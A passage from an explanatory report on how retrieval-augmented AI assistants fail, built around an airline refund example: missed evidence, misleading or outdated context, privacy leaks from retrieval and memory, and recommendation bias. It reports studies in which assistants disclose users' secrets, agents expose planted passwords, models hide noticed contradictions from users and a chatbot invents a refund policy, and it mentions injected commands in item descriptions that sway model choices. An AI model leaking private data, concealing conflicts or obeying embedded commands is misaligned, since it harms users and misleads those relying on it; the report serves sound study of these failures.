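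Wei and colleagues gave an agent a checklist of unanswered sub-questions without changing the retriever. On 1,000 questions that required several linked facts, wrong answers attributed to missing evidence fell from 382 to 234, or from 69% to 44% of all wrong answers. With another embedding model, that share fell from 66% to 48%. Because the retriever was the same, it must already have been able to return any passage that only the checklist agent found.

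The total number of wrong answers fell much less, from 551 to 533. Part of the shift comes from labelling. If the checklist agent prematurely marked a sub-question as answered, Wei and colleagues counted a reasoning error even if a passage was missing. The same mistake by the original agent usually counted as missing evidence. Reasoning errors rose from 9% to 26% of wrong answers, so the headline figures probably overstate how much evidence the checklist recovered.

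### Repeated searches and long contexts

An agent that can search again may correct a bad first query. In *AgenticRAG* (2026), a single search put 8.41% of the relevant documents in first place on average. With repeated searches and the ability to open documents, the figure was 43.49% for GPT-5-mini and 49.59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gain is so large partly because the search tool traded some quality for speed. In the Taiwanese history study, the agent found the required document only after its first round of searching for 18 of 120 questions, and on those it scored 0.54 points higher on average than the single-search system.

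Repeated searching seems to help most when a differently worded query can find the document. In tests by Tchuindjo and colleagues, it tripled the score for congressional hearings but barely changed the score for chatbot conversations, where evidence of a failure may be spread over many turns.

The airline could also skip the search and put its whole rulebook in the context. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's limit as 1.05 million tokens, enough for many rulebooks. Including the whole rulebook removes the risk that a search will miss the rule, but makes every question more expensive. If the rulebook takes up 300,000 tokens and five passages take up 2,000, each question needs 150 times as much input. Storing the processed text for reuse can reduce the price.

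The model can also overlook a rule that is in its context. *SCOUT* (2026) notes that leading models almost always find a sentence planted in a very long text. But it also cites a 2024 benchmark on which accuracy fell sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the key information was implicit. Newer models may do better.

Banerjee and colleagues found that long contexts avoided the losses from splitting and from incomplete retrieval. But their news test was easier for the long-context models, which received every article they needed plus 20 others, while the retriever had to search all 609. An airline whose documents exceed the context limit would still have to choose which to include, and could leave out the February rule.

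## How does retrieved text lead a model to a wrong answer?

Even when the search finds the February rule, other passages that come with it can mislead the model. *Context contamination* is false, irrelevant, outdated or misapplied text in the context that worsens the answer. When the passenger asks about her Lisbon refund, the airline's assistant could encounter four kinds:

- **False text.** A help page gives the deadline for claiming a refund as 3 days, when the rule allows 30.
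- **True text about the wrong person, date or place.** The March fare rules are accurate, but the passenger bought her ticket in February.
- **Irrelevant text.** A passage describes the airline's lounge in Lisbon.
- **Text left over from earlier turns.** The passenger asked about vouchers ten minutes ago, and the assistant's reply is still in the context.

Documents can also contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the model, so any channel that delivers text to a model could be used to attack it.

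### Accurate text about the wrong date or place

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares false text with true text that doesn't apply to the question. Its 959 multiple-choice questions each have a correct answer, a particular wrong answer called the *lure*, two other wrong answers, and the option "Insufficient information". For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The correct passage gives the rate for that date. The misapplied passage gives the true rate for 1 January 2016, and the false passage claims that the 2016 rate applied in 2015, so both support the same lure.

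Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered the questions. The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage, which left between 388 and 512 per model. If a model then chose the lure, the passage had changed an answer that would have been right. The models chose the lure at these average rates:

| Passages supplied | True but misapplied | False |
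|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| With the correct passage, average of both orders | 0.9% | 21.0% |
| Correct passage first | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading passage first | 1.4% | 38.1% |

OLMo-2-13B raised the average for misapplied text considerably. It chose the lure 72.8% of the time, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. The rate also depended on the kind of mismatch. It was 7.6% for one set of questions about places and 73.6% for questions about people or things that share a name.

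Adding the correct passage almost eliminated the harm from misapplied text, probably because the two passages don't conflict. For example, California can have one minimum wage in 2015 and another in 2016. A false passage contradicts the correct one, so the model can't follow both. Even though these models had already answered the questions correctly from memory, they gave the false passage's answer about a fifth of the time.

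For the airline, this suggests that the March rule does little damage if the February rule is also in the context and both include their dates. Every passage in the test stated its date, place or subject. If the March rule lost its date when the system split the rulebook, it would seem to apply to every ticket, so its effect may be closer to that of false text.

Models often failed to detect a mismatch even when the passage stated it. In a separate task with 200 of the questions, Wang and colleagues asked models whether each passage applied, and the models rejected only 62.4% of the misapplied passages. Detecting the mismatch helped, but models still chose the lure on 20.3% of the questions whose misapplied passage they had rejected. The judgment and the answer came from separate requests, so a model may have detected the mismatch when asked about it but missed it when answering.

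### The order of passages

Models given one correct and one false passage were nearly ten times as likely to choose the false answer when the false passage came first. Retrieval systems usually list passages by rank, so if a retriever ranks a faulty machine-written summary above the airline's official rule, the summary enters the context in the more influential position.

The cause of the order effect is unclear. The passages came after the question and the answer options, so the first passage was also closest to the question. Putting the question last could show whether being first or being close to the question matters more. Order made little difference for misapplied text, which rarely misled models once the correct passage was present.

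### Telling a model to use only its documents

A developer can try to prevent such errors with an instruction. Wang and colleagues told the models to answer only from passages that applied to the question, not to correct those passages from outside knowledge, and to abstain if applicable information was missing or contradictory. When the models had only a misapplied passage, their answers changed as follows:

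| Answer | Original prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| Lure | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Insufficient information | 12.2% | 77.9% |

Instructing the models not to answer when no passage applied prevented about 14 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 50 correct ones. The models made fewer errors mainly because they answered less often. When the only passage was the correct one, the instruction lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% across all 959 questions.

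The instruction gave little protection against false text: the lure rate fell only from 75.4% to 69.4%. A false passage is written as if it applies to the question, so a model that follows the instruction has to give the wrong answer. The instruction called for abstention when the models had both the correct and the false passage, but they abstained only 44.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct, misled and abstaining answers together, because a low error rate can hide a loss of correct answers.

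*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) found an even stronger effect in a smaller test. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B was given three passages per question and told to answer only from them. The test used 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known facts, with 147 runs per condition.

| Context | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None, with an instruction to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
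| Unaltered retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

The model scored about six points higher without retrieval, though the comparison isn't exact because it needed a different instruction when it had no passages. It could name the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team from memory, but answered "Not enough information" when the retrieved passages didn't mention the team. When the passages were irrelevant, it abstained every time, even on questions it could answer without them.

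Fasolino also altered the retrieved passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a "not". Among questions the model had answered correctly from the original passages, it failed on 35.7% when one passage was altered, 54.0% when two were and 72.0% when all three were. Many of these failures were abstentions. The share of answers that repeated an inserted falsehood peaked at 23.5% when two passages were altered. More than half of the answers that repeated a falsehood also declined to commit to it, so an abstention doesn't prove that a model has rejected the false text.

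A model should rely on its documents or its memory, whichever is more likely to be right. Memory was the better source for Kaepernick's team, but it is a poor source for an airline's private refund deadline. Telling the airline's assistant to use only its documents keeps it from supplying another airline's deadline. The accuracy that Fasolino's model lost on famous facts is mostly irrelevant here. But the assistant then can't correct a false help page, so the airline has to keep false pages out of the document store.

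### Answers that small models overlook

A model can also fail to use a passage that contains the answer. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) selected questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA that each model could not answer alone, then supplied a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. The models, which had 360 million to 7 billion parameters, still missed 85% to 100% of these answers. In most failures, the response had little to do with the passage.

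Retrieved passages also led the models to wrong answers on questions they had previously answered correctly. Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of these models, got 41.6% of those questions wrong when given a passage containing the answer, and 51.2% when given ordinary search results. Telling a model to use the context only if it helped didn't solve the problem. In a smaller test, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 12.5% with that instruction, 12.0% when told to answer from the context, and 19.5% without retrieval.

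These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Pandey counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording after minor clean-up, so "the tower was built between 1887 and 1889" would be marked wrong if the expected answer was "1889". More lenient scoring raised the 7B model's success on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. Some passages may also have contained the right words by coincidence, without supporting the answer.

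The format of the task also affects how well a model uses a correct passage. The six models in MisleadQA chose the right answer 98.7% of the time when they had the correct passage, but that passage was a single claim and the answer was one of five options. Finding an answer in a 100-word passage and writing it out is harder. A developer who runs a small model on a phone or a private server should therefore test whether the model uses the passages it is given before paying for better search.

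### How irrelevant text interferes

It is less obvious why a passage about an airport lounge should affect an answer about refunds, since the passage doesn't suggest a different answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *The Intrusion Pathway*, which studies open models with about 7 billion parameters. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers measured how the score for "Berlin" changed when they put different text before "The capital of Germany is".

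| Added text | Kind | Change in Berlin's score |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Correct | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | True of another country | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | Random word | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | Irrelevant | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | Irrelevant, longer | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | False | −2.6 |

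A change of −1.1 in the score of "Berlin" cuts its odds by two thirds relative to any word whose score stays the same. The sentence about France helped, apparently by showing the model what kind of answer to give. This is consistent with the harm from misapplied text in MisleadQA, because the passage there supplied a plausible answer to the question, while Paris isn't a plausible capital of Germany.

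The proposed mechanism involves *attention heads*, components that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word. It works roughly as follows:

1. The model processes "Germany" normally, and what it knows about the country remains available.
2. It also builds up associations for the irrelevant words, such as "computers".
3. A small group of heads, which the researchers call *intrusion heads*, shifts some attention from the question to the irrelevant text.
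4. These heads then contribute more to words related to computers and less to "Berlin".

The loss of support for "Berlin" comes mainly from the last step. The irrelevant text weakens the question's support for the right answer by taking attention away from the question, rather than by pushing directly against the answer.

To test this, Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten attention heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added text. This recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distracting text across four benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and medicine. In another test, they took the model's internal state from a run without the distracting text and substituted it at the point where the model predicts the next word. That recovered 97.6% of the loss, which suggests that nearly all the damage passes through that point.

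Neither technique is ready for the airline to use. Replacing the internal state requires a clean run for comparison, and an application that had the clean context could use the answer from that run. Blocking the heads requires access to the model's internals, and someone has to identify which text to block. The intrusion heads also account for only part of the loss, and the researchers did not test much larger models.

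### Similar documents and long contexts

Larger models may be much less sensitive to irrelevant text. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models 270 questions about long documents such as reports, manuals and court filings. Each model first received only the document containing the answer. The researchers then added either two or four documents on a similar topic that did not contain the answer, or the same number of randomly chosen documents of similar length.

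| Documents supplied | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Source and two random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Source and two similar | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Source and four random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Source and four similar | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

GPT-5 mini did worse with similar documents than with random ones, by 3.0 points with two documents and 4.1 points with four. The difference was statistically significant when the two-document and four-document results were combined. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no consistent effect, and Grok 4.3 did worse with similar documents only when there were four.

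Length alone had little effect on GPT-5 mini. Adding four random documents roughly tripled the text but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. Differences of a few points are uncertain, because the researchers ran each test once and the sets of similar documents were slightly longer than the random ones. Still, the results suggest that near-identical fare rules are a bigger risk for an airline than the lounge description.

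The position of the right document in the context can also affect the answer. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues, found that models answered best when the evidence was near the start or end. MUDDLE kept the source in the same position for every model in a given test, so it doesn't show how much position still affects newer models.

### Text left over from earlier turns

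Contamination can also come from the model's own earlier replies, which are usually in the context. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5.2 continue 150 real conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked the responses for errors carried over from earlier replies, and found them in 14.3% of the 729 turns and 39.3% of the conversations.

In the most common kind, the model persisted with an earlier task or style after the user had changed the request. It also reused unsuitable code and repeated facts it had invented. In one example, a user asked for code to analyse data with one method and later asked for a different method. The new code kept a setting that belonged only to the first method.

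To rule out length as the cause, Huang and colleagues took the turns with the three most common kinds of error and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length. The checker then found none of those errors, so length alone was not enough to cause them. But the test's design partly guaranteed this result, because a model can't copy a setting from a reply that is no longer there. Generating a new answer might also have removed some errors by chance.

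A model can also keep treating old context as relevant after the subject changes. Sinha, Steck and colleagues at Netflix (*Beyond Continuity*, 2026) joined unrelated conversations and asked models which earlier turns were relevant to the latest message. When the topic had just changed, the right answer was none. In factual conversations, Llama 3.1 8B selected earlier turns at 88% of topic changes, GPT-4o at 0.2%, and the reasoning model o3 at 0.3%. In personal conversations, o3 did so at 31%. Most models also got worse at detecting topic changes as conversations grew longer. These are older models, and the test did not measure whether selecting irrelevant turns made their answers worse.

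One remedy is to remove earlier replies, but the model needs them to understand a message such as "Make it Saturday instead". *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that removing earlier replies helped GPT-5.4 less when the next message depended more on them. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary is a compromise, and Huang and colleagues found that it often worked better than keeping the full text.

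### Larger models and contradictory documents

MisleadQA used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to check its questions but did not test how easily those models could be misled. The best evidence on larger models comes from a study of slightly older ones, *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (Havaldar and Santus, 2026), which tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and four other models on facts about 2,135 public companies. For a question about Apple, the false context could be a description of Johnson & Johnson with Apple's name substituted. A milder version kept Johnson & Johnson's name, so the text was true but about the wrong company. As in MisleadQA, the false text did more harm than the true text about another subject. Larger models generally resisted both better than smaller ones, but the false text still misled them.

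In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) examined whether newer models warn the user about a contradiction. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B on questions that all five could already answer. They then gave each model a document supporting a wrong answer.

The models chose the document's answer in most cases on every set of questions except one, which used openly absurd claims. Only about a third of all responses mentioned a conflict. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own knowledge most often. Gemini and the two open models, DeepSeek and Qwen, frequently noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation for the user. If a chat interface hid the reasoning, the user would not learn that the model had noted a conflict.

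Some models noticed the conflict and followed the document anyway. Similarly, *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) reports that when a model's stored notes about a user contradicted each other, models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often described the contradiction without asking the question that would resolve it. Performance can also vary greatly by subject. In *KC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on conflicting information, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 79.7% of personal-assistant tasks but only 7.0% of tasks in the Region category.

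Luo, Rath and colleagues also gave the five models practical tasks based on false documents, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the error more often than the others, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse. Neither was safer in every respect. All five models became less likely to mention a conflict as the document became more plausible, with the share of responses flagging the problem falling from nearly all for the least plausible documents to about a quarter for the most plausible.

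The models themselves rated plausibility, and the researchers didn't test whether an instruction to report contradictions would help. It might help with public facts, but it would do little about the wrong refund deadline on the airline's help page, because three days is believable and a model that has never seen the real rule has nothing to compare it with.

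## How does retrieval expose private information?

Retrieved text can be accurate, relevant and up to date and still do harm if the wrong person reads it. Suppose the Lisbon passenger asks why her refund is taking so long. The best match in the airline's store might be a letter telling another passenger on the same flight that the airline has withheld his refund because of an unpaid debt. If the assistant repeats this, the result is *information leakage*, which means disclosing information to someone who should not have it, or in a setting where it does not belong.

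Developers often put all of an organisation's documents into one store and let the application search it under its own account, which can read everything. The search ranks documents by their similarity to the question, so a private letter gets the same score whether a customer or the head of refunds is asking. Unless another component removes the letter, it enters the context, and the answering model then has to recognise that it is private and leave it out.

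Leaks of this sort differ in who is entitled to what:

- **The asker has no right to the information.** A passenger receives details from another passenger's file.
- **The asker may read the information, but the organisation has barred AI tools from processing it.** A manager at the airline asks for a summary of her emails, and the assistant includes one with a confidential label.
- **The asker may read the information, but the answer goes to someone who may not.** The manager asks for a draft reply to a supplier, and the draft mentions a merger discussed elsewhere in her mailbox.

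Checking whether the asker is allowed to read each document prevents only the leak to the passenger, because the manager is allowed to read everything the assistant used.

### Secrets repeated to the wrong person

*PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) measures how often assistants reveal a user's secrets to other people. In its opening example, a user confides to a colleague that she is resigning, then asks her assistant to write to her manager about "future goals". The search returns that chat because it is relevant, and the draft tells the manager about her new job.

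For the test, a language model generated 31,972 documents for 48 simulated people, including emails, chats and purchase histories. Each secret had a list of the people allowed to know it. Five models then answered messages in a simulated person's voice, using passages from that person's documents. Another model played an acquaintance and spent up to ten rounds asking about a secret or discussing related topics.

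When the acquaintance was not allowed to know the secret, the retriever fetched a document containing it in 62.8% of turns. The assistants disclosed the secret in 15.8% of conversations. The first rate is per turn and the second is per conversation, so the gap between them doesn't show how many secrets the models held back.

Every conversation targeted a secret, so leaks should be rarer in ordinary use, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted only complete disclosures and ignored hints. Secrets leaked almost as often in conversations that only touched on related subjects (15.3%) as in response to direct questions (16.3%), which suggests that an assistant could reveal a secret to someone who wasn't looking for it.

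The researchers repeated the test with an instruction to protect the user's secrets. For direct questions, the share of conversations with a leak changed as follows:

| Model | No privacy instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.6% | 18.1% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 18.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.3% | 6.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 26.6% | 10.1% |

Over both kinds of conversation, the reported average leak rate fell from 15.8% to 5.1%. Averaging the individual models' rates equally gives 16.2% and 6.1%. The retriever still fetched secrets in 62.3% of turns, so all of the improvement came from the answering models. Kimi-K2 leaked more often under direct questioning and slightly less often otherwise.

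The instruction reduced how often the models wrongly withheld secrets from people who were allowed to know them, from 35.7% of conversations to 27.8%, so it did not simply make the models say less. GPT-5-Nano was an exception, as its rate rose from 23.9% to 38.4% in the indirect conversations.

### Leaks that grow with memory

Some assistants save notes from their conversations and search them later, and these notes accumulate information about more and more people. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant at a medical practice that has notes on Patient A's diabetes treatment and her family's heart problems. When Patient B asks about diabetes medication, the assistant retrieves those notes and uses them in its reply, even though nobody has attacked the system and each step worked as designed.

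Counting such errors over time can't show whether memory causes them, because the requests may change too. When the researchers ran an assistant on a mailbox from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations accumulated even without memory as the emails became more numerous and more sensitive. They therefore froze the memory after every 200 messages and tried the same 40 requests each time. They counted a violation as *memory-induced* only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something in the retrieved notes. Besides privacy leaks, violations included outdated facts and promises the assistant had no authority to make.

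In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar, the rate of memory-induced violations generally rose as the memory grew. The rate reached roughly 30–50% for designs that searched widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that favoured recent messages. The researchers stress-tested the designs with requests that had caused violations in a pilot run, so these rates do not describe everyday use. With randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but followed the same trend.

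The rates are also too high because Claude Sonnet 3.5, the judge that counted the violations, flagged some that weren't there. Human reviewers checked 855 pairs of replies and confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge's labels attributed to memory, though they found none that the judge had missed. The judge was least accurate on privacy, where 95 of its 156 confidentiality flags were false. It often flagged normal office work or treated a person's own records as someone else's. In one case it flagged the assistant for revealing information about a patient whom the reply never mentioned.

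Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the rates equally at every memory size, so the upward trend is real. That is plausible but not certain, because the judge can mistake a person's own records for someone else's only after the memory contains some of that person's records. This error could therefore become more common as the memory fills.

Better evidence for the trend comes from a test that needed no judge. The researchers planted unique fake passwords in the files of software agents and searched everything the agents wrote for those strings. As unrelated memory grew from nothing to 20,000 tokens, the agents exposed the passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and platform. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so one task changes a rate by five percentage points. The cause was also different, as the agents exposed the passwords by following their own saved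 notes. The researchers think the agents examined these notes less critically as the memory grew.

### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. An organisation can attach a "Confidential" label to an email and set a rule that excludes labelled items from Copilot. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails despite these rules.

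According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft said in a 3 February advisory that a "code issue" had let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seem to have been unaffected. By 10 February, Microsoft was distributing a fix and expected to finish by 24 February.

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft as saying that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The user had written the emails, so by this account nobody could use Copilot to read a colleague's confidential mail. The separate rule against machine processing failed. A company might need that rule because a contract restricts how it handles a client's data, or because an employee could paste an unlabelled summary into a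 message to someone else.

TechInformed notes that public copies of Microsoft's incident record do not give the date the defect first appeared, the number of organisations affected or the number of emails processed.

After the fix, Office365ITPros tested the rule with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The rule worked as it should, although the reply still confirmed that the email existed.

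Microsoft's encryption settings also allow an organisation to let someone open a file without letting Copilot use its content. When a label encrypts a file, Copilot can use the content only if the user has both a "view" right and an "extract" right.

### Checking the asker's permissions

To prevent leaks to people with no right to the information, a system can store each passage with its document's *access control list*, which names the people and groups who may read the document. It then searches only the passages that the asker may read. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because a letter about another passenger's debt never enters the context and the model cannot repeat it, however the question is worded.

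The guarantee depends on the lists being right. Microsoft says Copilot shows users only data they have permission to view, but employees can often view far more than anyone intended. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) lists the usual causes: sites shared with the whole company, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. The TikTok is a sketch in which an employee learns of her dismissal when Copilot uses a file marked "Don't Share" to help with her goals.

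The sketch is fiction, but Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told John that agents had revealed important information to the wrong employees in "many cases". Bargury gave no figures, and Zenity sells products for monitoring agents, but the explanation is convincing. An employee who could technically open a sensitive file used to need hours of searching to find it, which protected it. An assistant can find the file while answering an ordinary question.

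The software also has to apply the check correctly. Copilot's exclusion rule was also a fixed rule, but a coding error disabled it for two folders.

Even with a correct check, the airline has to update the search index whenever someone changes jobs or a document gets a new owner, and it has to apply the check to the assistant's own records. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems, points out that saved questions and answers can contain private text, which a later search may return to another user. The review rated remedies from 0 to 1, giving access control for the store of embeddings 0.65 for relevance in the literature but only 0.17 for maturity. The papers also covered the exposure of documents to unauthorised colleagues much less than the removal of personal details before customers could see them.

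### Checking everyone who will read the answer

The asker's permissions can't prevent the leak about the merger, because the manager may read her own mailbox and the supplier may not. In September 2025, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, proposed checking the rights of every participant. If *P* is the set of people involved in an exchange and *A(d)* is the set of people who may read document *d*, the document may enter the context only if

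P ⊆ A(d)

Everyone in *P* must also be in *A(d)*. Suppose Alice asks for a draft reply to Bob with a copy to Charlie. Alice may read documents 1, 2, 3 and 4, Bob may read 2, 3 and 5, and Charlie may read 3, 4 and 5. Only document 3 passes, because all three people may read it. For a shared document, the participants are all the people who can read it.

If a document fails the check, an assistant that shows Alice its draft can ask for her explicit consent to use the document, but one that sends messages by itself must leave it out. In the resignation example, the manager had no right to read the chat with the colleague, so the rule would have kept the chat out of the draft unless the user agreed.

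Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to models trained on an organisation's documents, because such a model can reveal their contents without searching them. Only people who may read every training document may use the model. An airline that wants one model for all its staff could therefore use only documents that all staff may read to train it. Very few people could use a model trained on personnel files. If a participant comes from outside the organisation, the system may have to fall back on a general model. Microsoft uses the training rule in its Copilot Tuning product. The paper proposes the retrieval rule but does not measure how it affects answer quality.

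That effect could be large for an airline. The assistant's replies go to passengers, who are allowed to read almost none of the airline's internal documents. If applied strictly, the rule would exclude the internal fare rule that entitles the Lisbon passenger to her refund. The airline would have to open that fare rule to customers or have an employee approve its use. Employees who had to approve documents all day might start approving them without reading them.

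Summaries need the same treatment, because they can combine documents that different people are allowed to read. In one of the memory tests, an assistant merged two employees' severance payments into a range of £15,000 to £25,000, then promised a third employee £20,000. Under the participant rule, only someone entitled to read both original emails should receive anything based on that summary. Microsoft has adopted a related rule for sensitivity labels. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that since July 2026, files generated by Copilot have inherited the highest label among their sources.

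### Redaction and instructions

Redaction removes private details before the system indexes or uses a document. Software can find names, addresses and card numbers fairly easily, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that many secrets contain no such identifier. The software would miss "I have accepted a job elsewhere", for example. Redaction also makes the store less useful to people entitled to see the details it removes. If the airline deletes booking numbers, its own staff can no longer search for a booking.

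A system can also exclude whole documents that a classifier flags as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a control of this kind for Cowork, another Microsoft assistant, with release estimated for January 2027. The control is meant to cover sensitive material that nobody has labelled, but it can't exclude material that the classifier fails to recognise.

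Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested a monitor that examines the request and the retrieved notes before the model answers. It caught 97.0% of memory-induced violations in the medical simulation and 98.4% in the registrar simulation. Its F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.57 imply that around half of its warnings were false alarms, and the labels it had to predict came from the same unreliable judge. Filters on finished answers can block a card number, but Bhatt and colleagues note that they can't determine whether an answer to Bob draws on documents that Bob may not read.

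Like an instruction to the model, all these methods reduce the chance of a leak but don't rule it out, because they depend on a classifier or a language model making the right decision every time. With the privacy instruction, assistants in *PrivacyBench* leaked in 5.1% of targeted conversations. At that rate, 20 independent conversations of this kind would have a 65% chance of at least one leak.

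An instruction is easy to add, though, and may still protect a document whose access list is wrong. The airline would have to test it on the model it uses, since the same instruction nearly eliminated leaks from Llama-4-Maverick under direct questioning but increased them from Kimi-K2.

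## What sways a model's recommendations besides quality?

After the airline's assistant finds the fare rules, it still has to offer the passenger one of six later flights to Lisbon. A language model can recommend options from memory, pick from search or database results, or act as an agent that opens listings and contacts sellers before buying something or returning a shortlist.

A recommendation shows *bias* when it changes because of something that doesn't affect the quality of the options. Suppose an assistant prefers the 10:15 flight, then switches to the 14:30 after someone adds "travellers' favourite" to the later flight's description. The 14:30 is no cheaper or faster than before, so the label alone caused the switch.

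### Flights that don't exist

A model that recommends from memory can invent a flight, with a plausible number and departure time. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists invented items among the new risks that language models bring to recommendation. A model can also suggest something no longer available, such as a flight from last year's timetable.

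Choosing from a current list removes most of this risk, because ordinary software can reject any answer that isn't on the list. The airline still has to check again at booking, in case someone else has taken the last seat. A list also can't stop a model from inventing the terms of a real option. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, cite Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a refund under a policy that did not exist. The company eventually had to honour the promise.

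But every list has an order, and sellers often write the descriptions in it. Both can influence the choice.

### Cues on a slightly weaker option

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, built a benchmark called BiasRecBench to measure how descriptions influence models. It has 200 cases in each of three tasks, typically with five options per case. One option is always better than the rest by a small margin:

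- **Paper review:** reviewers had scored the best paper above 7 and its rivals between 5 and 6.
- **Shopping:** the best product meets every requirement in the shopper's query, and its rivals miss one.
- **Hiring:** the best candidate meets all three criteria (education, experience and skills), and the rivals meet two.

Each model first chose from the plain options. The researchers then added a cue to one of the weaker options, either by inserting a sentence or by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the description, and asked again. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model picked the best option before and after the cue was added.

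| Task and cue | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers: prestigious affiliation | 92.5 → 60.0 | 95.0 → 57.0 | 94.0 → 84.0 | 85.0 → 68.0 |
| Papers: claimed popularity | 92.5 → 67.0 | 90.0 → 78.0 | 94.0 → 86.0 | 85.0 → 69.0 |
| Papers: boastful rewriting | 92.5 → 92.5 | 87.0 → 84.0 | 94.0 → 92.0 | 85.0 → 89.0 |
| Papers: command to choose it | 92.5 → 82.0 | 93.0 → 79.0 | 94.0 → 88.0 | 85.0 → 89.0 |
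| Shopping: invented top brand | 86.5 → 76.5 | 93.5 → 84.5 | 86.0 → 77.5 | 89.5 → 84.0 |
| Shopping: claimed popularity | 86.5 → 62.5 | 84.0 → 55.5 | 86.0 → 66.5 | 89.5 → 71.0 |
| Shopping: urgent sales offer | 86.5 → 84.0 | 72.0 → 72.5 | 86.0 → 68.0 | 89.5 → 90.0 |
| Shopping: command to choose it | 86.5 → 40.5 | 92.5 → 97.0 | 86.0 → 77.5 | 89.5 → 88.0 |
| Hiring: praise from a chief executive | 64.5 → 44.0 | 83.5 → 41.5 | 82.0 → 73.5 | 80.0 → 74.5 |
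| Hiring: famous university or employer | 64.5 → 54.0 | 87.0 → 87.5 | 82.0 → 72.0 | 80.0 → 86.5 |
| Hiring: a rival job offer | 64.5 → 71.0 | 76.5 → 83.5 | 82.0 → 86.0 | 80.0 → 88.0 |
| Hiring: command to choose the candidate | 64.5 → 25.5 | 67.5 → 94.5 | 82.0 → 61.5 | 80.0 → 55.0 |

Claimed popularity, a prestigious affiliation, an invented top brand and an executive's praise each lowered every model's accuracy. Boasting and pressure mostly failed to sway the models. Only GPT-4o became much less accurate when shown an urgent sales offer, and all four models became more accurate when a weaker candidate claimed to have a rival job offer. Gemini 3 Pro resisted commands far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in shopping and hiring, but prestigious affiliations and executive praise lowered its accuracy more.

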